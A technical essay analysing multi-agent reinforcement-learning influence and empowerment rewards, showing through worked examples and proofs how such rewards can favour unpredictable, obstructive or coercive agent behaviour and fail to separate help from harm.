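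The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues makes almost the same distinction as Nozick. It uses the probabilities of the target's actions, and in a grid game an action is an attempt. A target that chooses "move left" has taken that action even if an obstacle blocks it.

If the influencer puts an invisible barrier in front of the apple, the target still goes for the apple half the time. Its expected apples fall from 0.5 to 0, but the influencer earns no reward because the target's action probabilities don't change. If the influencer used the barrier half the time, a measure based on whether the target reaches the apple would give it 0.311 bits. Transfer empowerment depends on the target's future observations, so it could be positive even when the influence reward is zero.

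The exemption may last only a moment. If the target detects that it hasn't moved and turns round at the next time step, the version of the method that uses learned predictions can still reward the influencer for the barrier. The bonus therefore favors obstacles that the target can see.

Shah and colleagues saw one agent physically constrain another in a simulation with a different information-based objective. An elastic tendon linked the tips of two pendulums, and each agent could apply torque only at its own hinge. Each agent maximised its own empowerment, here its capacity to control its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were more equal, both could get upright together, though each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent did.

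The stronger agent had no bonus for affecting the weaker one, so the weaker agent's loss was a side effect. When Shah and colleagues instead had one agent maximise the other's empowerment, the assisted agent got upright in many cases where it could not have alone. This objective favours help over hindrance, at least as far as control over one's own movement is a benefit, because the designer specifies whose control should increase.

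### Why the influencer needs a responsive target

If the target stops responding to anything, every row of its response table is the same and the influencer earns no more reward. The influence reward therefore discourages some of the worst things an influencer could do.

In the apple example, an influencer that usually leaves the target alone but permanently confines it with probability 0.01 earns 0.986 bits on the step when it does so, provided the target then stops trying to reach apples. It earns nothing afterwards. Alternating unpredictably between helping and blocking earns 0.531 bits at every step and exceeds that total by the second step. A target with more options could increase the reward for confinement, but an action with probability 0.01 can never earn more than log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, however drastic it is. Jaques and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which means that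 each further step of delay makes a reward count 1% less. At that rate, an endless stream of 0.531 bits per step is worth 53.1 bits.

In Jaques and colleagues' Box Trapped test, a free agent can either open the box holding another agent or eat apples, which never run out. Agents trained without the influence reward never opened the box. Agents trained with it did so in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. In one run that Jaques and colleagues plotted, the free agent's influence reward spiked when it opened the box at the second step. Release was the only big change it could make, since the other agent began in the worst position and could not be locked up again. If the door could also close, the free agent could have earned further rewards by shutting the other agent in and letting it out.

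Coercion between people has a similar requirement. Schelling writes that the victim must have something to lose and must be able to avoid the loss by giving in. Someone who will be killed either way has no reason to give in, and a driver can't intimidate an empty vehicle by threatening a collision. He describes how Genghis Khan at first exterminated his enemies but later forced captives to march ahead of his army, because living hostages gave him power over the people who cared about them.

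The influence reward gives an influencer reason to preserve the target's capacity to respond, but a target can keep that capacity while it is badly off. Preserving it may even cause the target to lose some freedom. Jaques and colleagues recognised that rewarding influence only over visible targets might encourage agents to stay close together, and considered that reasonable because people also seek company. But an influencer could also keep a target close by blocking its ways out, which would leave the target free to react but unable to leave.

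The table below uses the apple example, except for the two threats, which come from the chore example. "Intermittent" and "varied" mean half the time, at random. In one-off blocking and permanent confinement, the influencer acts with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the target alone.

| Behaviour | Influence reward | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Steady help | 0 | 0.9 apples per step, up from 0.5 |
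| Intermittent help | 0.147 bits per step | 0.7 apples per step |
| Standing threat | 0 | Payoff of −2.24 per step, down from −0.24 |
| Varied threat | 0.473 bits per step | Payoff of −1.24 per step |
| One-off blocking | 0.522 bits once if the target reacts, otherwise 0 | Loses 0.4 of an apple once if it reacts, or 0.5 if the barrier is invisible |
| Permanent confinement | 0.986 bits once if the target stops trying, otherwise 0 | Loses all later apples |

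## Why a predictable agent earns nothing

Steady help and a standing threat both earn zero in the table above because any influencer that always takes the same action in a given state gets no influence reward.

### The proof

Suppose that in state s the influencer takes action a* with probability 1. Every other action then has a weight of 0 in the marginal policy:

p(a_j | s) = Σ_b p(a_j | b, s) · p(b | s) = p(a_j | a*, s).

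The marginal policy is the target's actual response, so the two distributions in the reward are the same:

c = D_KL( p(a_j | a*, s) ‖ p(a_j | a*, s) ) = 0.

The proof makes no assumption about what a* is or how the target would respond to any other action. Even if the target would respond very differently, those rows of the response table drop out of the calculation because the influencer never takes those actions. Changing the measure makes no difference, since the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two identical distributions is also zero, and the pointwise value is log₂ 1 = 0 whatever the target does.

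As with the standing threat, a reward of zero doesn't show that the influencer lacks power over the target. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) make a related point about robot arms and the objects they push in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that if an object's movement depends on the robot's action under one policy, it also does so under every policy that gives each possible action some probability. A deterministic policy gives probability to only one action in each state, so it can hide an influence that exists. They replace the robot's own policy with a uniform distribution over actions, and a similar baseline would also make the reward here nonzero.

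### Two upper limits

A policy that is nearly deterministic earns nearly nothing, and Bayes' rule shows how little. Write π(a) for the probability that the influencer takes action a in state s. The ratio inside the reward can be turned round,

p(a_j | a, s) / p(a_j | s) = p(a | a_j, s) / π(a),

and the reward for action a becomes

c(a) = log₂ [1 / π(a)] − Σ p(a_j | a, s) log₂ [1 / p(a | a_j, s)],

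where the sum covers the target's actions. The first term measures how surprising the action is to someone who knows the influencer's policy. The second is the surprise that remains, on average, for someone who has also seen how the target responded. It can't be negative, so

c(a) ≤ log₂ [1 / π(a)].

Averaging over the influencer's actions gives the limit for the whole policy:

I(a_k; a_j | s) = H(a_k | s) − H(a_k | a_j, s) ≤ H(a_k | s).

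An action the influencer takes half the time can earn at most 1 bit. The limit falls to 0.152 bits for an action it takes 90% of the time, and to 0.014 bits at 99%. The average reward can't exceed the entropy of the influencer's policy, which for three actions is at most log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The influencer reaches these limits only if the target's response always reveals which action the influencer took.

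Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same decomposition for a single agent that earns a reward for controlling its own next state. One part of the reward is −log π(a), the surprise term above. The other comes from a network that infers the agent's action from the states before and after it. So the agent does best by acting unpredictably in ways that can be identified from the change in state.

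Some designers want this effect. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) splits the mutual information between agents' actions into the entropy of each agent's own actions and a term for predicting the other agents' actions. It presents the added entropy as a way for agents to explore together. An agent needs to try different things while it is learning, but the influence reward keeps favouring variety after the agent has found out what works, unless the designer lowers the reward's weight.

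### Rare actions earn more

In the apple example, suppose the influencer helps 90% of the time and blocks 10% of the time. The target's marginal probability of going for the apple is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the rewards are

help: 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.82) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.18) = 0.036 bits,

block: 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.82) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.18) = 1.786 bits.

The average is 0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 1.786 = 0.211 bits. Blocking accounts for a tenth of the steps and about 85% of the bonus.

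| Share of steps with help | Reward for each help (bits) | Reward for each block (bits) | Average reward (bits) | Entropy of the influencer's policy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1.000 |
| 75% | 0.168 | 1.146 | 0.412 | 0.811 |
| 90% | 0.036 | 1.786 | 0.211 | 0.469 |
| 99% | 0.0005 | 2.437 | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| 100% | 0 | none occur | 0 | 0 |

The two figures swap if the influencer instead blocks 90% of the time, so the rarer action gets the larger bonus, whether it helps or harms.

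To earn a large reward, an action must be rare and must also change how the target responds. If the influencer helps 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the target alone, each lapse earns 0.527 bits, less than a third of what a block would earn. If it chooses at random between two ways of clearing the path and the target responds identically to both, neither earns anything, even though the influencer's policy has plenty of entropy.

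The same requirement explains why the reward for a block levels off. The limit of log₂ [1 / π(a)] grows without bound as blocking becomes rarer, but the reward never rises above the 2.54 bits given earlier for a rare block, because the target sometimes stays put even after help. If an influencer blocks 1% of the time and the target stays put, there is only an 8% chance that a block was the cause.

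### Why training moves towards randomness

The best policy for mutual information is random, but that doesn't prove training would lead to it. Jaques and colleagues trained their agents with a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely when it brings more reward than expected. Such a method treats each reward as a number that the agent's policy can't change, but the influence reward depends on that policy. As the influencer blocks more often, the marginal policy shifts, which changes the reward for every action.

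For a small change in the influencer's policy, the change in the average reward has two terms:

dI = Σ_a c(a) dπ(a) + Σ_a π(a) dc(a).

The gradient of mutual information has two parts. The first comes from choosing some actions more often and others less often while their rewards stay fixed. The second comes from the change in the rewards. An ordinary policy-gradient update uses only the first, so if the second mattered, training might not maximize mutual information.

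The second term turns out to be zero. Write m(a_j) for the marginal policy. With the response table fixed, m is the only part of c that changes, so

Σ_a π(a) dc(a) = −(1 / ln 2) Σ_{a_j} [ Σ_a π(a) p(a_j | a, s) ] · dm(a_j) / m(a_j).

The expression in square brackets is m(a_j), which cancels the denominator and leaves

−(1 / ln 2) Σ_{a_j} dm(a_j) = 0.

The last sum is zero because probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in one is matched by an equal total decrease in the others. The constant of about 1.44 in the earlier derivative of mutual information comes from this term and cancels for the same reason.

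*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves the result for a related reward, which measures one agent's influence on another's next state instead of its next action. In this setting, an agent's policy also affects how often the agents reach each state. The paper accounts for this in the usual policy-gradient way, by estimating the gradient from sampled runs. The final update is an ordinary policy-gradient update with the pointwise influence value added to the reward at every step. Training can therefore make an influencer more random without a special algorithm, and without the influencer representing its own predictability.

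In the apple example, the rewards for blocking and helping differ by 1.750 bits when the influencer helps 90% of the time. Moving one percentage point from helping to blocking should therefore raise the average reward by about 0.0175 bits. It actually rises from 0.211 to 0.228 bits, an increase of 0.0172 before rounding. The increase is slightly smaller than the estimate because the gap between the rewards narrows as blocking becomes more common.

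The cancellation occurs only with KL divergence and the pointwise value that averages to it. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, training need not follow the gradient of the average reward, but it still follows the rewards for individual actions, which have the same pattern. The influencer that helps 90% of the time would earn 0.010 bits for each help and 0.421 bits for each block.

The pull towards randomness is weak if the influencer is already almost deterministic. An agent can't learn the value of an action it never tries, and it learns slowly about one it rarely tries. Policy networks usually score each action and convert the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. With two actions, training changes the scores in proportion to the gap between the rewards multiplied by both probabilities. This product is 0.158 when the influencer blocks 10% of the time, and 0.0025 when it blocks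 0.1% of the time. An influencer could therefore keep a steady habit for a long time even though varying it would earn more. Training starts from random policies, which makes this less likely, but Jaques and colleagues phased in the influence reward gradually, so some of their influencers may have formed habits before it reached full strength.

### When the bonus outweighs the task

An influencer that cares about the task has to give something up in order to be unpredictable. Suppose that α is 1 and that each help earns the influencer 1 more from the environment than each block does, with leaving the target alone worth halfway between. By the convexity argument used earlier, leaving the target alone then never beats both of the other actions, so only the share of helping, h, needs to be chosen. Apart from a constant, the influencer's average reward per step is

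h + β · I(h),

where I(h) is the average influence reward. Moving a little probability from helping to blocking costs 1 per unit of probability and gains β times the gap between the two influence rewards. In this example, the gap is

0.8 × log₂ [ m / (1 − m) ], with m = 0.1 + 0.8h.

The gap is largest when the influencer always helps, at 2.536 bits. If β is below 1 / 2.536, or about 0.39, even the first block is a net loss, so the influencer always helps. Above that value, it blocks just often enough to shrink the gap to 1/β. For example, it blocks 10% of the time when β is about 0.57, because the gap at that share is 1.750 bits.

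The threshold exists because the target's response is noisy. Suppose instead that the target always goes for the apple after help and never after a block. The response now identifies the action, so each action earns its full limit of log₂ [1 / π(a)], which has no ceiling as the action becomes rarer. However small β is, a sufficiently rare block earns more than it costs. The best share of blocking is

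1 / (1 + 2^(1/β)),

which is above zero for every positive β.

| Influence weight β | Best share of blocking, noisy response | Best share of blocking, noiseless response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 36.7% | 41.4% |

An influencer therefore has more incentive to act unpredictably when its target responds more consistently. Targets usually become more consistent as they learn, so an influencer could begin to vary its behaviour late in training even if β stays the same.

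In the noiseless case, the average influence reward equals the entropy of the influencer's policy, so the influencer's objective has the same form as one that many single-agent methods use on purpose. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning Policies for Multi-Agent Control* (2020) describes this objective, in which the agent gets a bonus at every step equal to the entropy of its policy times a number called the temperature. Here β serves as the temperature. The paper lists benefits of this objective, such as wider exploration and an even split between equally good actions, and describes random policies as useful for cooperative tasks.

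An entropy bonus rewards all randomness alike, even when it affects nobody. An agent can earn it by varying its route across an empty room. The influence reward applies only to variation that changes what the target does, so it concentrates randomness in the actions the target reacts to.

The threshold also scales with how much the influencer would lose by blocking instead of helping. If helping were worth only 0.1 more to it than blocking, the threshold for the noisy target would fall from 0.39 to 0.039. Unpredictability therefore appears first in the choices that matter least to the influencer, even if they matter greatly to the target.

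The weights that Jaques and colleagues used are large enough for the effect to be possible. In the version with learned predictions, which measured influence with KL divergence, the best weights were 0.620 in Cleanup and 2.521 in Harvest, and an apple gave a reward of 1 in both games. Both weights exceed the threshold for a choice that loses the influencer one apple, which is 0.39 if the divergence is measured in bits and 0.57 if it uses natural logarithms. The comparison assumes a target that responds as strongly as the one in the apple example, and real targets may often respond less.

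### Private information

So far, the influencer and the target have shared the state s. In many environments, though, each agent sees only part of the world, so an influencer can be fully predictable to itself but not to the target.

Suppose there is an apple behind a wall half of the time, and the influencer can see whether it is there but the target can't. The influencer always moves right if it sees an apple and stays still if it doesn't. The target goes right with probability 0.9 after seeing the influencer move and 0.1 after seeing it stay still. The reward depends on the probabilities the algorithm assigns to the influencer's two actions when calculating the marginal policy. s_k denotes what the influencer sees, and s_j denotes what the target sees.

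| Weights for the influencer's actions | Move | Stay still | Marginal probability that the target goes right, if the influencer moves | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer's own policy, p(a_k \| s_k) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| What the target could predict, p(a_k \| s_j) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.531 bits |

The influencer earns nothing when the reference distribution is its own policy, because that policy is deterministic and the earlier proof applies. If the reference distribution is instead the target's best prediction, the influencer earns as much as one that tosses a coin. The average reward is then at most H(a_k | s_j), the target's uncertainty about what the influencer will do, which can come from the influencer's private knowledge as well as from randomness. In Cleanup, Jaques and colleagues observed an influencer of roughly this kind that moved only when it was pursuing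 an apple.

This exception lets an influencer be consistent and still earn the bonus, but it doesn't favour help over harm. If the influencer helped whenever a hidden light was green and blocked whenever it was red, it would earn 0.531 bits for each action, even if the light had nothing to do with the task.

Belikov gives a single-agent example of how much the conditioning matters. An agent always turns left in one room and right in another, so its actions carry a lot of information about which room it is in. But once the room is known, the action is certain, and the mutual information between the action and the next state is close to zero. For an influencer, the result similarly depends on whether the calculation conditions on whatever corresponds to the room.

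The 2019 paper by Jaques and colleagues supports two answers to whether a deterministic influencer can earn a reward. The main text weights the alternative actions by p(a_k | s_j) and later adds the target's memory to the conditions. Read literally, these weights are the target's prediction of the influencer's action, so a deterministic influencer with private information can earn a reward. The supplement proves that the average reward is mutual information, but it conditions everything on a variable z that stands for all the relevant views and memories. If z includes the influencer's own view and memory, the weights are the influencer's own policy, and a deterministic influencer earns zero. The proof works in either case because each choice of conditions defines a valid mutual information, but the two quantities differ.

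They describe sampling several alternative actions and averaging the target's responses, but they don't give a separate distribution for the sampling. The influencer's own policy would be the easiest choice, since its network already produces those probabilities, whereas a prediction from the target's point of view would need another model. The documentation for the public code, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019), gives a command for training the learned-prediction version with five agents but doesn't specify the weighting.

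Wang and colleagues' formula is clearer. Its baseline averages over the first agent's possible states and actions, given only the second agent's state and action, so the first agent's position counts as part of its influence. A deterministic agent can earn this reward if its position affects what happens to the second agent and can't be inferred from the second agent's state and action.

### Entropy bonuses in the 2019 experiments

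If the influence reward makes agents more random, they should need less of any other reward for randomness. Jaques and colleagues also gave their agents a small entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, and used a random search to find its best strength for each model. A lower strength for the influence models would suggest that the influence reward was already supplying some of the randomness.

The table compares each influence model with A3C, the standard learning method it builds on, and with a model that has the same structure but no influence reward.

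| Version and game | A3C | Same structure, no influence reward | With influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, Cleanup | 0.00176 | 0.00176 | 0.000248 |
| Basic, Harvest | 0.000687 | 0.00184 | 0.00025 |
| Messages, Cleanup | 0.00176 | 0.000249 | 0.00305 |
| Messages, Harvest | 0.000687 | 0.000174 | 0.00220 |
| Learned predictions, Cleanup | 0.00176 | 0.00176 | 0.00176 |
| Learned predictions, Harvest | 0.000687 | 0.00495 | 0.00223 |

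The basic version fits the expectation, since its best entropy setting was about a seventh of the matching model's in both games. But these runs didn't use KL divergence. Also, only one of the five agents in Cleanup and three of the five in Harvest were influencers, yet the tables list a single entropy setting for each model. Part of the difference may therefore reflect what suited the targets.

In the message version, the entropy bonuses for movements were about 12 times those of the matching model. This doesn't contradict the expectation, because the influence reward applied only to the part of the network that chose messages. The part that chose movements learned from the environment's reward alone, so there is no reason to expect it to need a smaller entropy bonus. The message part had its own entropy bonus, 0.000789 in Cleanup and 0.00208 in Harvest. The settings chosen in the search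 still encouraged some extra randomness in the messages, but the matching model has no corresponding figure to compare.

The version with learned predictions is the closest test, because it applied KL divergence to the agents' ordinary actions. In Harvest, its best setting was less than half that of the matching model, but more than three times that of A3C. In Cleanup, the best setting was 0.00176 for all three. The matching model in the basic version has the same value, and a random search would be unlikely to produce the same number each time, so Jaques and colleagues probably carried it over from one model to the next. If so, the Cleanup row isn't evidence either way.

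Even the favourable comparisons are indirect. The best entropy bonus depends on the learning rate and other settings that changed at the same time, and it reflects how strongly the designers rewarded randomness, not how random the agents became. A more direct test would train otherwise identical agents with and without the influence reward, then compare the entropy of their policies in states where a target was watching.

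## What changes when influence is measured against a different baseline

An influencer that always helps gets no reward because the baseline comes from its own policy. A designer can use a different baseline or change what the reward measures. Several such changes remove the incentive to act randomly, but few make the reward depend on whether the influence helps or harms.

### Other reference distributions

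Let ρ(b) be the reference distribution, the weight that each of the influencer's possible actions gets in the baseline. The baseline and the reward are then

m_ρ(a_j) = Σ_b p(a_j | b, s) · ρ(b),

c_ρ(a_k) = D_KL( p(a_j | a_k, s) ‖ m_ρ ).

Setting ρ equal to the influencer's own policy π gives the influence reward used so far. A uniform reference gives every action the same weight. In the apple example, the baseline chance of going for the apple is then (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.5, whatever the influencer usually does. Always helping and always blocking each earn 0.531 bits per step, and always leaving the target alone earns 0.

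To see why variety no longer matters, split the logarithm in the reward into two parts, one comparing the response with the influencer's own marginal policy m_π and one comparing m_π with m_ρ. Averaged over the influencer's actions, this gives

Σ_a π(a) c_ρ(a) = I(a_k; a_j | s) + D_KL( m_π ‖ m_ρ ).

An influencer that helps 90% of the time and blocks the other 10% gets 0.211 bits from the first term and 0.320 from the second. One that always helps gets 0 and 0.531. Both total 0.531 bits, because as the influencer becomes more predictable, the second term rises by as much as the first falls.

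With any fixed reference, each action has a fixed reward, so no mixture of actions can have a higher average reward than the best single action. The best action's reward is at least the channel capacity C, because under the policy that achieves capacity, the mutual-information term is C and the other term can't be negative, which makes the average reward at least C.

The reward still doesn't distinguish help from harm, because the baseline is still a weighted average of the rows of the response table. Changing the baseline can even make the harm more consistent. The earlier influencer loses 0.05 of an apple by helping and 0.02 by blocking, with β at 0.2. When the baseline used its own policy, it did best by blocking about 54% of the time and helping the rest. With a uniform baseline, blocking yields 0.086 after subtracting the loss and helping yields 0.056, so its best policy is to block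 every time.

The uniform reference also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the list includes two ways to block, and the target responds identically to both, the baseline falls to 0.4. Helping then earns 0.794 bits and either kind of block earns 0.326. If the list instead had two equivalent ways to help and one way to block, blocking would earn 0.794 bits and either kind of help would earn 0.326.

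A "do nothing" reference puts all the weight on leaving the target alone. In the original example, the rewards are again 0.531 bits for helping, 0.531 for blocking and 0 for leaving the target alone, but they differ when the target starts from another position.

| Chance that a target left alone goes for the apple | Help | Block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.653 bits | 0.053 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
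| 0.8 | 0.053 bits | 1.653 bits |

An influencer therefore earns about 31 times as much at every step for blocking a capable target as for helping it. The reward also has no upper limit, because ρ is zero for both helping and blocking. In general, an action can earn at most log₂ [1 / ρ(a)], which is 1.585 bits for a uniform reference over three actions. If a target left alone goes for the apple 99.9% of the time, a block earns 8.50 bits. The designer must also decide which action counts as doing nothing, but an influencer that stands still in a doorway is blocking it.

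Measuring influence against either fixed reference requires knowing how the target would respond to actions that the influencer may never take. If the influencer always helps during training, the target never practises responding to a block, and a network that predicts the target's behaviour has no examples of that response to learn from. The reward then depends on guesses for the missing rows of the response table.

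### A capped divergence

With n = (p + m) / 2 for the average of the response p and the baseline m, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(p, m) = ½ D_KL(p ‖ n) + ½ D_KL(m ‖ n).

Since n is the average of p and m, neither p/n nor m/n can exceed 2, so the divergence can't exceed log₂ 2, or 1 bit. This limits the reward for a rare action. If an influencer almost always helps and its own policy is the reference, it receives 0.531 bits for an occasional block, compared with 2.54 under KL divergence.

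The reward still favours randomness and doesn't distinguish help from harm, but rare blocks become worthwhile only at a higher influence weight, β. If the influencer earns 1 more in environment reward for each help than for each block, the threshold for β rises from 0.39 to 1.88. With a perfectly consistent target, KL divergence made some blocking worthwhile at any positive β, whereas under Jensen–Shannon divergence the influencer always helps unless β is above 1.

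In Cleanup, the best Jensen–Shannon weight Jaques and colleagues found was 0.146. At that weight, an action can add at most 0.146 per target to the influencer's reward, while an apple is worth 1. They reported that their results were robust to the choice of measure, which makes sense if the measures create the same basic incentives.

### The target's next state

Instead of the target's next action, a designer can use its next state, s′_j:

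c = D_KL( p(s′_j | a_k, s) ‖ p(s′_j | s) ).

The average is the mutual information I(a_k; s′_j | s). If a target that goes for the apple always reaches it, and the state records only whether the target reached it, the numbers in the apple example stay the same. Swapping good states for bad ones leaves the reward unchanged, just as swapping actions did.

However, a state-based reward covers more kinds of harm. The influencer can now earn a reward for the invisible barrier described earlier, and for unconditional harm. Suppose the target's state includes what it owns, and the influencer takes 4 from it half the time, whatever the target does. The action-based reward is zero because the target's behaviour doesn't change, but the state-based reward is 1 bit because the influencer's action can be determined exactly from the target's holdings. Giving the target 4 half the time, instead of taking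 it, would also earn 1 bit.

*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a reward of this kind to a shared team reward. Each agent gets a bonus for influencing each teammate's next state, which the paper describes as enabling an agent to take control of others. Yu and colleagues also measure influence on teammates' futures, but they compare the action taken with several valid alternatives instead of an average over the agent's own policy, so an agent that always takes the same action in a given situation can still earn their reward.

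### Subtracting the baseline

KL divergence compares probabilities by their ratio, so rare actions earn a large reward when the baseline is the influencer's own policy. A reward that subtracts the baseline depends on the difference instead of the ratio.

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts how much an agent's action will change the parts of the state that respond to it directly. It then subtracts the average change expected under the agent's current policy:

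Δ(a) = |ŝ′(a) − s| − Σ_b π(b) |ŝ′(b) − s|,

where ŝ′(a) is the predicted next state after action a. Suppose helping changes one such variable by 2 and leaving the target alone doesn't change it. An influencer that helps 90% of the time gets 0.2 for helping and −1.8 for leaving alone. The average is zero, as it is for every policy. But the gap between the actions is always 2, however rare either becomes, so training favours helping every time. The absolute value signs keep the reward indifferent to direction, and a block that changes the variable by −2 would earn as much as the help.

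Wang and colleagues noted that mutual information doesn't show how valuable an interaction is, and proposed a measure called the Value of Interaction. Like the value influence of Zhou and colleagues, it is the difference between the target's expected return and an average, but it averages over the influencer's state as well as its action. In a one-step version of the apple example, the two measures are the same.

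If the influencer always helps, the measure falls to zero. But a block would then score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the influencer has no reason to vary its behaviour. A zero reward for predictable behaviour therefore encourages randomness only when departing from the habit would score higher. With the Value of Interaction, the target's return includes any exploration bonus, so an interaction can count as valuable because it leads the target somewhere new.

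### Rewarding the ability to influence

Transfer empowerment measures how much influence the influencer could have, using whichever action probabilities would give it the most. In its original form it looks at the target's future observations. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, use the target's next action instead:

E(s) = max_ω I(a_k; a_j | s),

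where ω is a hypothetical policy for the influencer. This is the channel capacity, 0.531 bits in the apple example. The influencer doesn't have to follow ω. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) makes the same distinction for a single agent, which calculates how it could affect the world without having to do so. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls the maximising distribution a device for scoring a state, not a model of behaviour.

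van der Heiden and colleagues describe this as potential influence, in contrast to the actual influence that Jaques and colleagues reward. Because of the entropy limit, rewarding actual influence may conflict with a good strategy that calls for the same action every time. Potential influence stays high under such a strategy, provided that the target would still react if the influencer did something else. An influencer that always helps can therefore receive 0.531 bits, and so can one that always blocks or always leaves the target alone.

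This no longer rewards blocking directly, but it still rewards being able to block. The capacity is 0.148 bits if the influencer can only help the target or leave it alone, and the same if it can only block the target or leave it alone. With all three options, the capacity is 0.531 bits. An influencer that can already help could therefore more than triple its reward by moving to where it can also block, even if it never intends to.

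The measure is also zero if the target succeeds or fails regardless of what the influencer does, so an influencer that made the target independent would lose its bonus. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment doesn't measure whether the target's reaction is good, and rely on a shared task reward to select useful reactions. Their method also trains the target to react, so the bonus shapes the behavior of both agents.

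Transfer empowerment was tested on games in which one agent sends symbols to guide another, the listener, to a landmark. In the easiest game, the listener's average final distance from the landmark was 0.221 with no influence bonus, 0.414 with transfer empowerment and 0.716 with the reward of Jaques and colleagues. In the hardest game, which added obstacles and hid the landmarks from the listener, the distances were 0.520, 0.440 and 1.076 respectively. The results fit the argument that rewarding actual influence interferes with a good strategy, although transfer empowerment also did worse than no bonus in the easiest game. The comparison is confounded because the agents given the Jaques reward used decentralised training and the others used centralised training.

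The table gives the average reward for three policies in the apple example. The next-state row assumes the target reaches the apple whenever it tries to.

| Measure | Always help | Always block | Equal mix of both | Favours random behaviour? | Distinguishes help from harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, own policy as reference | 0 | 0 | 0.531 bits | Yes | No |
| KL, uniform reference | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | No | No |
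| KL, "do nothing" reference | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | No | No |
| Jensen–Shannon, own policy as reference | 0 | 0 | 0.147 bits | Yes, but less | No |
| Mutual information with next state | 0 | 0 | 0.531 bits | Yes | No |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | No | No |
| Value of Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 (+0.4 for help, −0.4 for a block) | No | Yes |

### A companion and an adversary

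Two video game characters show how little transfer empowerment determines whether an agent is friendly. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a companion that supports the player. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used the same approach to design an adversary. Neither character learns from rewards. At each turn it looks a few moves ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected value of

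α_own · E_own + α_player · E_player + α_transfer · E_transfer.

E_own is the character's empowerment, its capacity to affect what it will itself observe. E_player is the player's equivalent. E_transfer is the character's capacity to affect what the player will observe. The default weights were:

| Term | Companion | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Character's own empowerment | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Player's empowerment | +0.5 | −0.5 |
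| Transfer empowerment | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Transfer empowerment and the character's own empowerment have positive weights in both papers. Only the weight on the player's empowerment changes sign. The other weights differ in size, and the adversary's game had more features, so the two papers don't form a controlled experiment. But a positive weight on transfer empowerment is compatible with either role.

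In both papers, the transfer term is meant to keep the character where it can affect the player. The companion's own empowerment is low in narrow corridors, where it has few ways to move, so without the transfer term it would stay in the middle of a room. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, it followed the player through the corridors. It also avoided standing directly in the player's way, because that would have reduced the player's empowerment.

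When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy as long as the weight on the player's empowerment was positive, whatever the other two weights were. In another scene, where enemies threatened both characters at once, the companion escaped first and then rescued the player, but it sacrificed itself if the player had only one health point left.

The designers had to adjust the game model to get these behaviours. They made injuries reduce the reliability of a character's actions, so that the companion could detect the effect of injuries on empowerment without looking far ahead. The companion also kept away from the player at first, because its predictions included the player shooting it, so the designers removed most such fatal actions from those predictions.

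The adversary started on a platform surrounded by lava, which damages any character standing in it. When it could only move, it approached the player and blocked its path. When the designers let it push, it shoved the player into the lava and prevented it from climbing out. When they then let it heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was close to death, it healed the player just enough to keep it alive, leaving it too weak to get back to the platform.

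Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that a living player gave the adversary something to control, which raised the adversary's own empowerment while the player's stayed low. When they reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, the adversary let the player die. So the healing depended on that term, and the small transfer weight wasn't enough to produce it. The healing would look like help to anyone who saw only that step, but the adversary had no reason to free the player. Like the influencer that needs a responsive target, it benefited from keeping the player alive.

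In another level, the adversary could fire distant turrets by standing on triggers. Its own empowerment did not indicate which trigger to use. Transfer empowerment was highest on and around the triggers whose turrets could hit the player, and the adversary used them to shoot the player on its way to the goal. Transfer empowerment can therefore lead an adversary to places where it can do damage, just as it can lead a companion to places where it can rescue someone.

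Both studies were qualitative. The researchers built a few small levels, chose the weights and described what happened. In the adversary study, they also controlled the player themselves. The results show that the formula can produce these behaviours, but not how often it would do so in other games.

Even the sign on the player's empowerment only roughly indicates whether the player benefits. In *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues give the example of a painting teacher who restricts students to certain techniques so that they can master them. They think temporary limits like this can be useful, but warn that permanent ones can become harmful.

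### Control over one's own future

Shah and colleagues showed with linked pendulums that a strong agent can come to dominate a weaker one just by maximising its own empowerment. Each agent calculates its empowerment by treating the other agents' actions as noise that interferes with its control, so restraining a neighbour can increase it.

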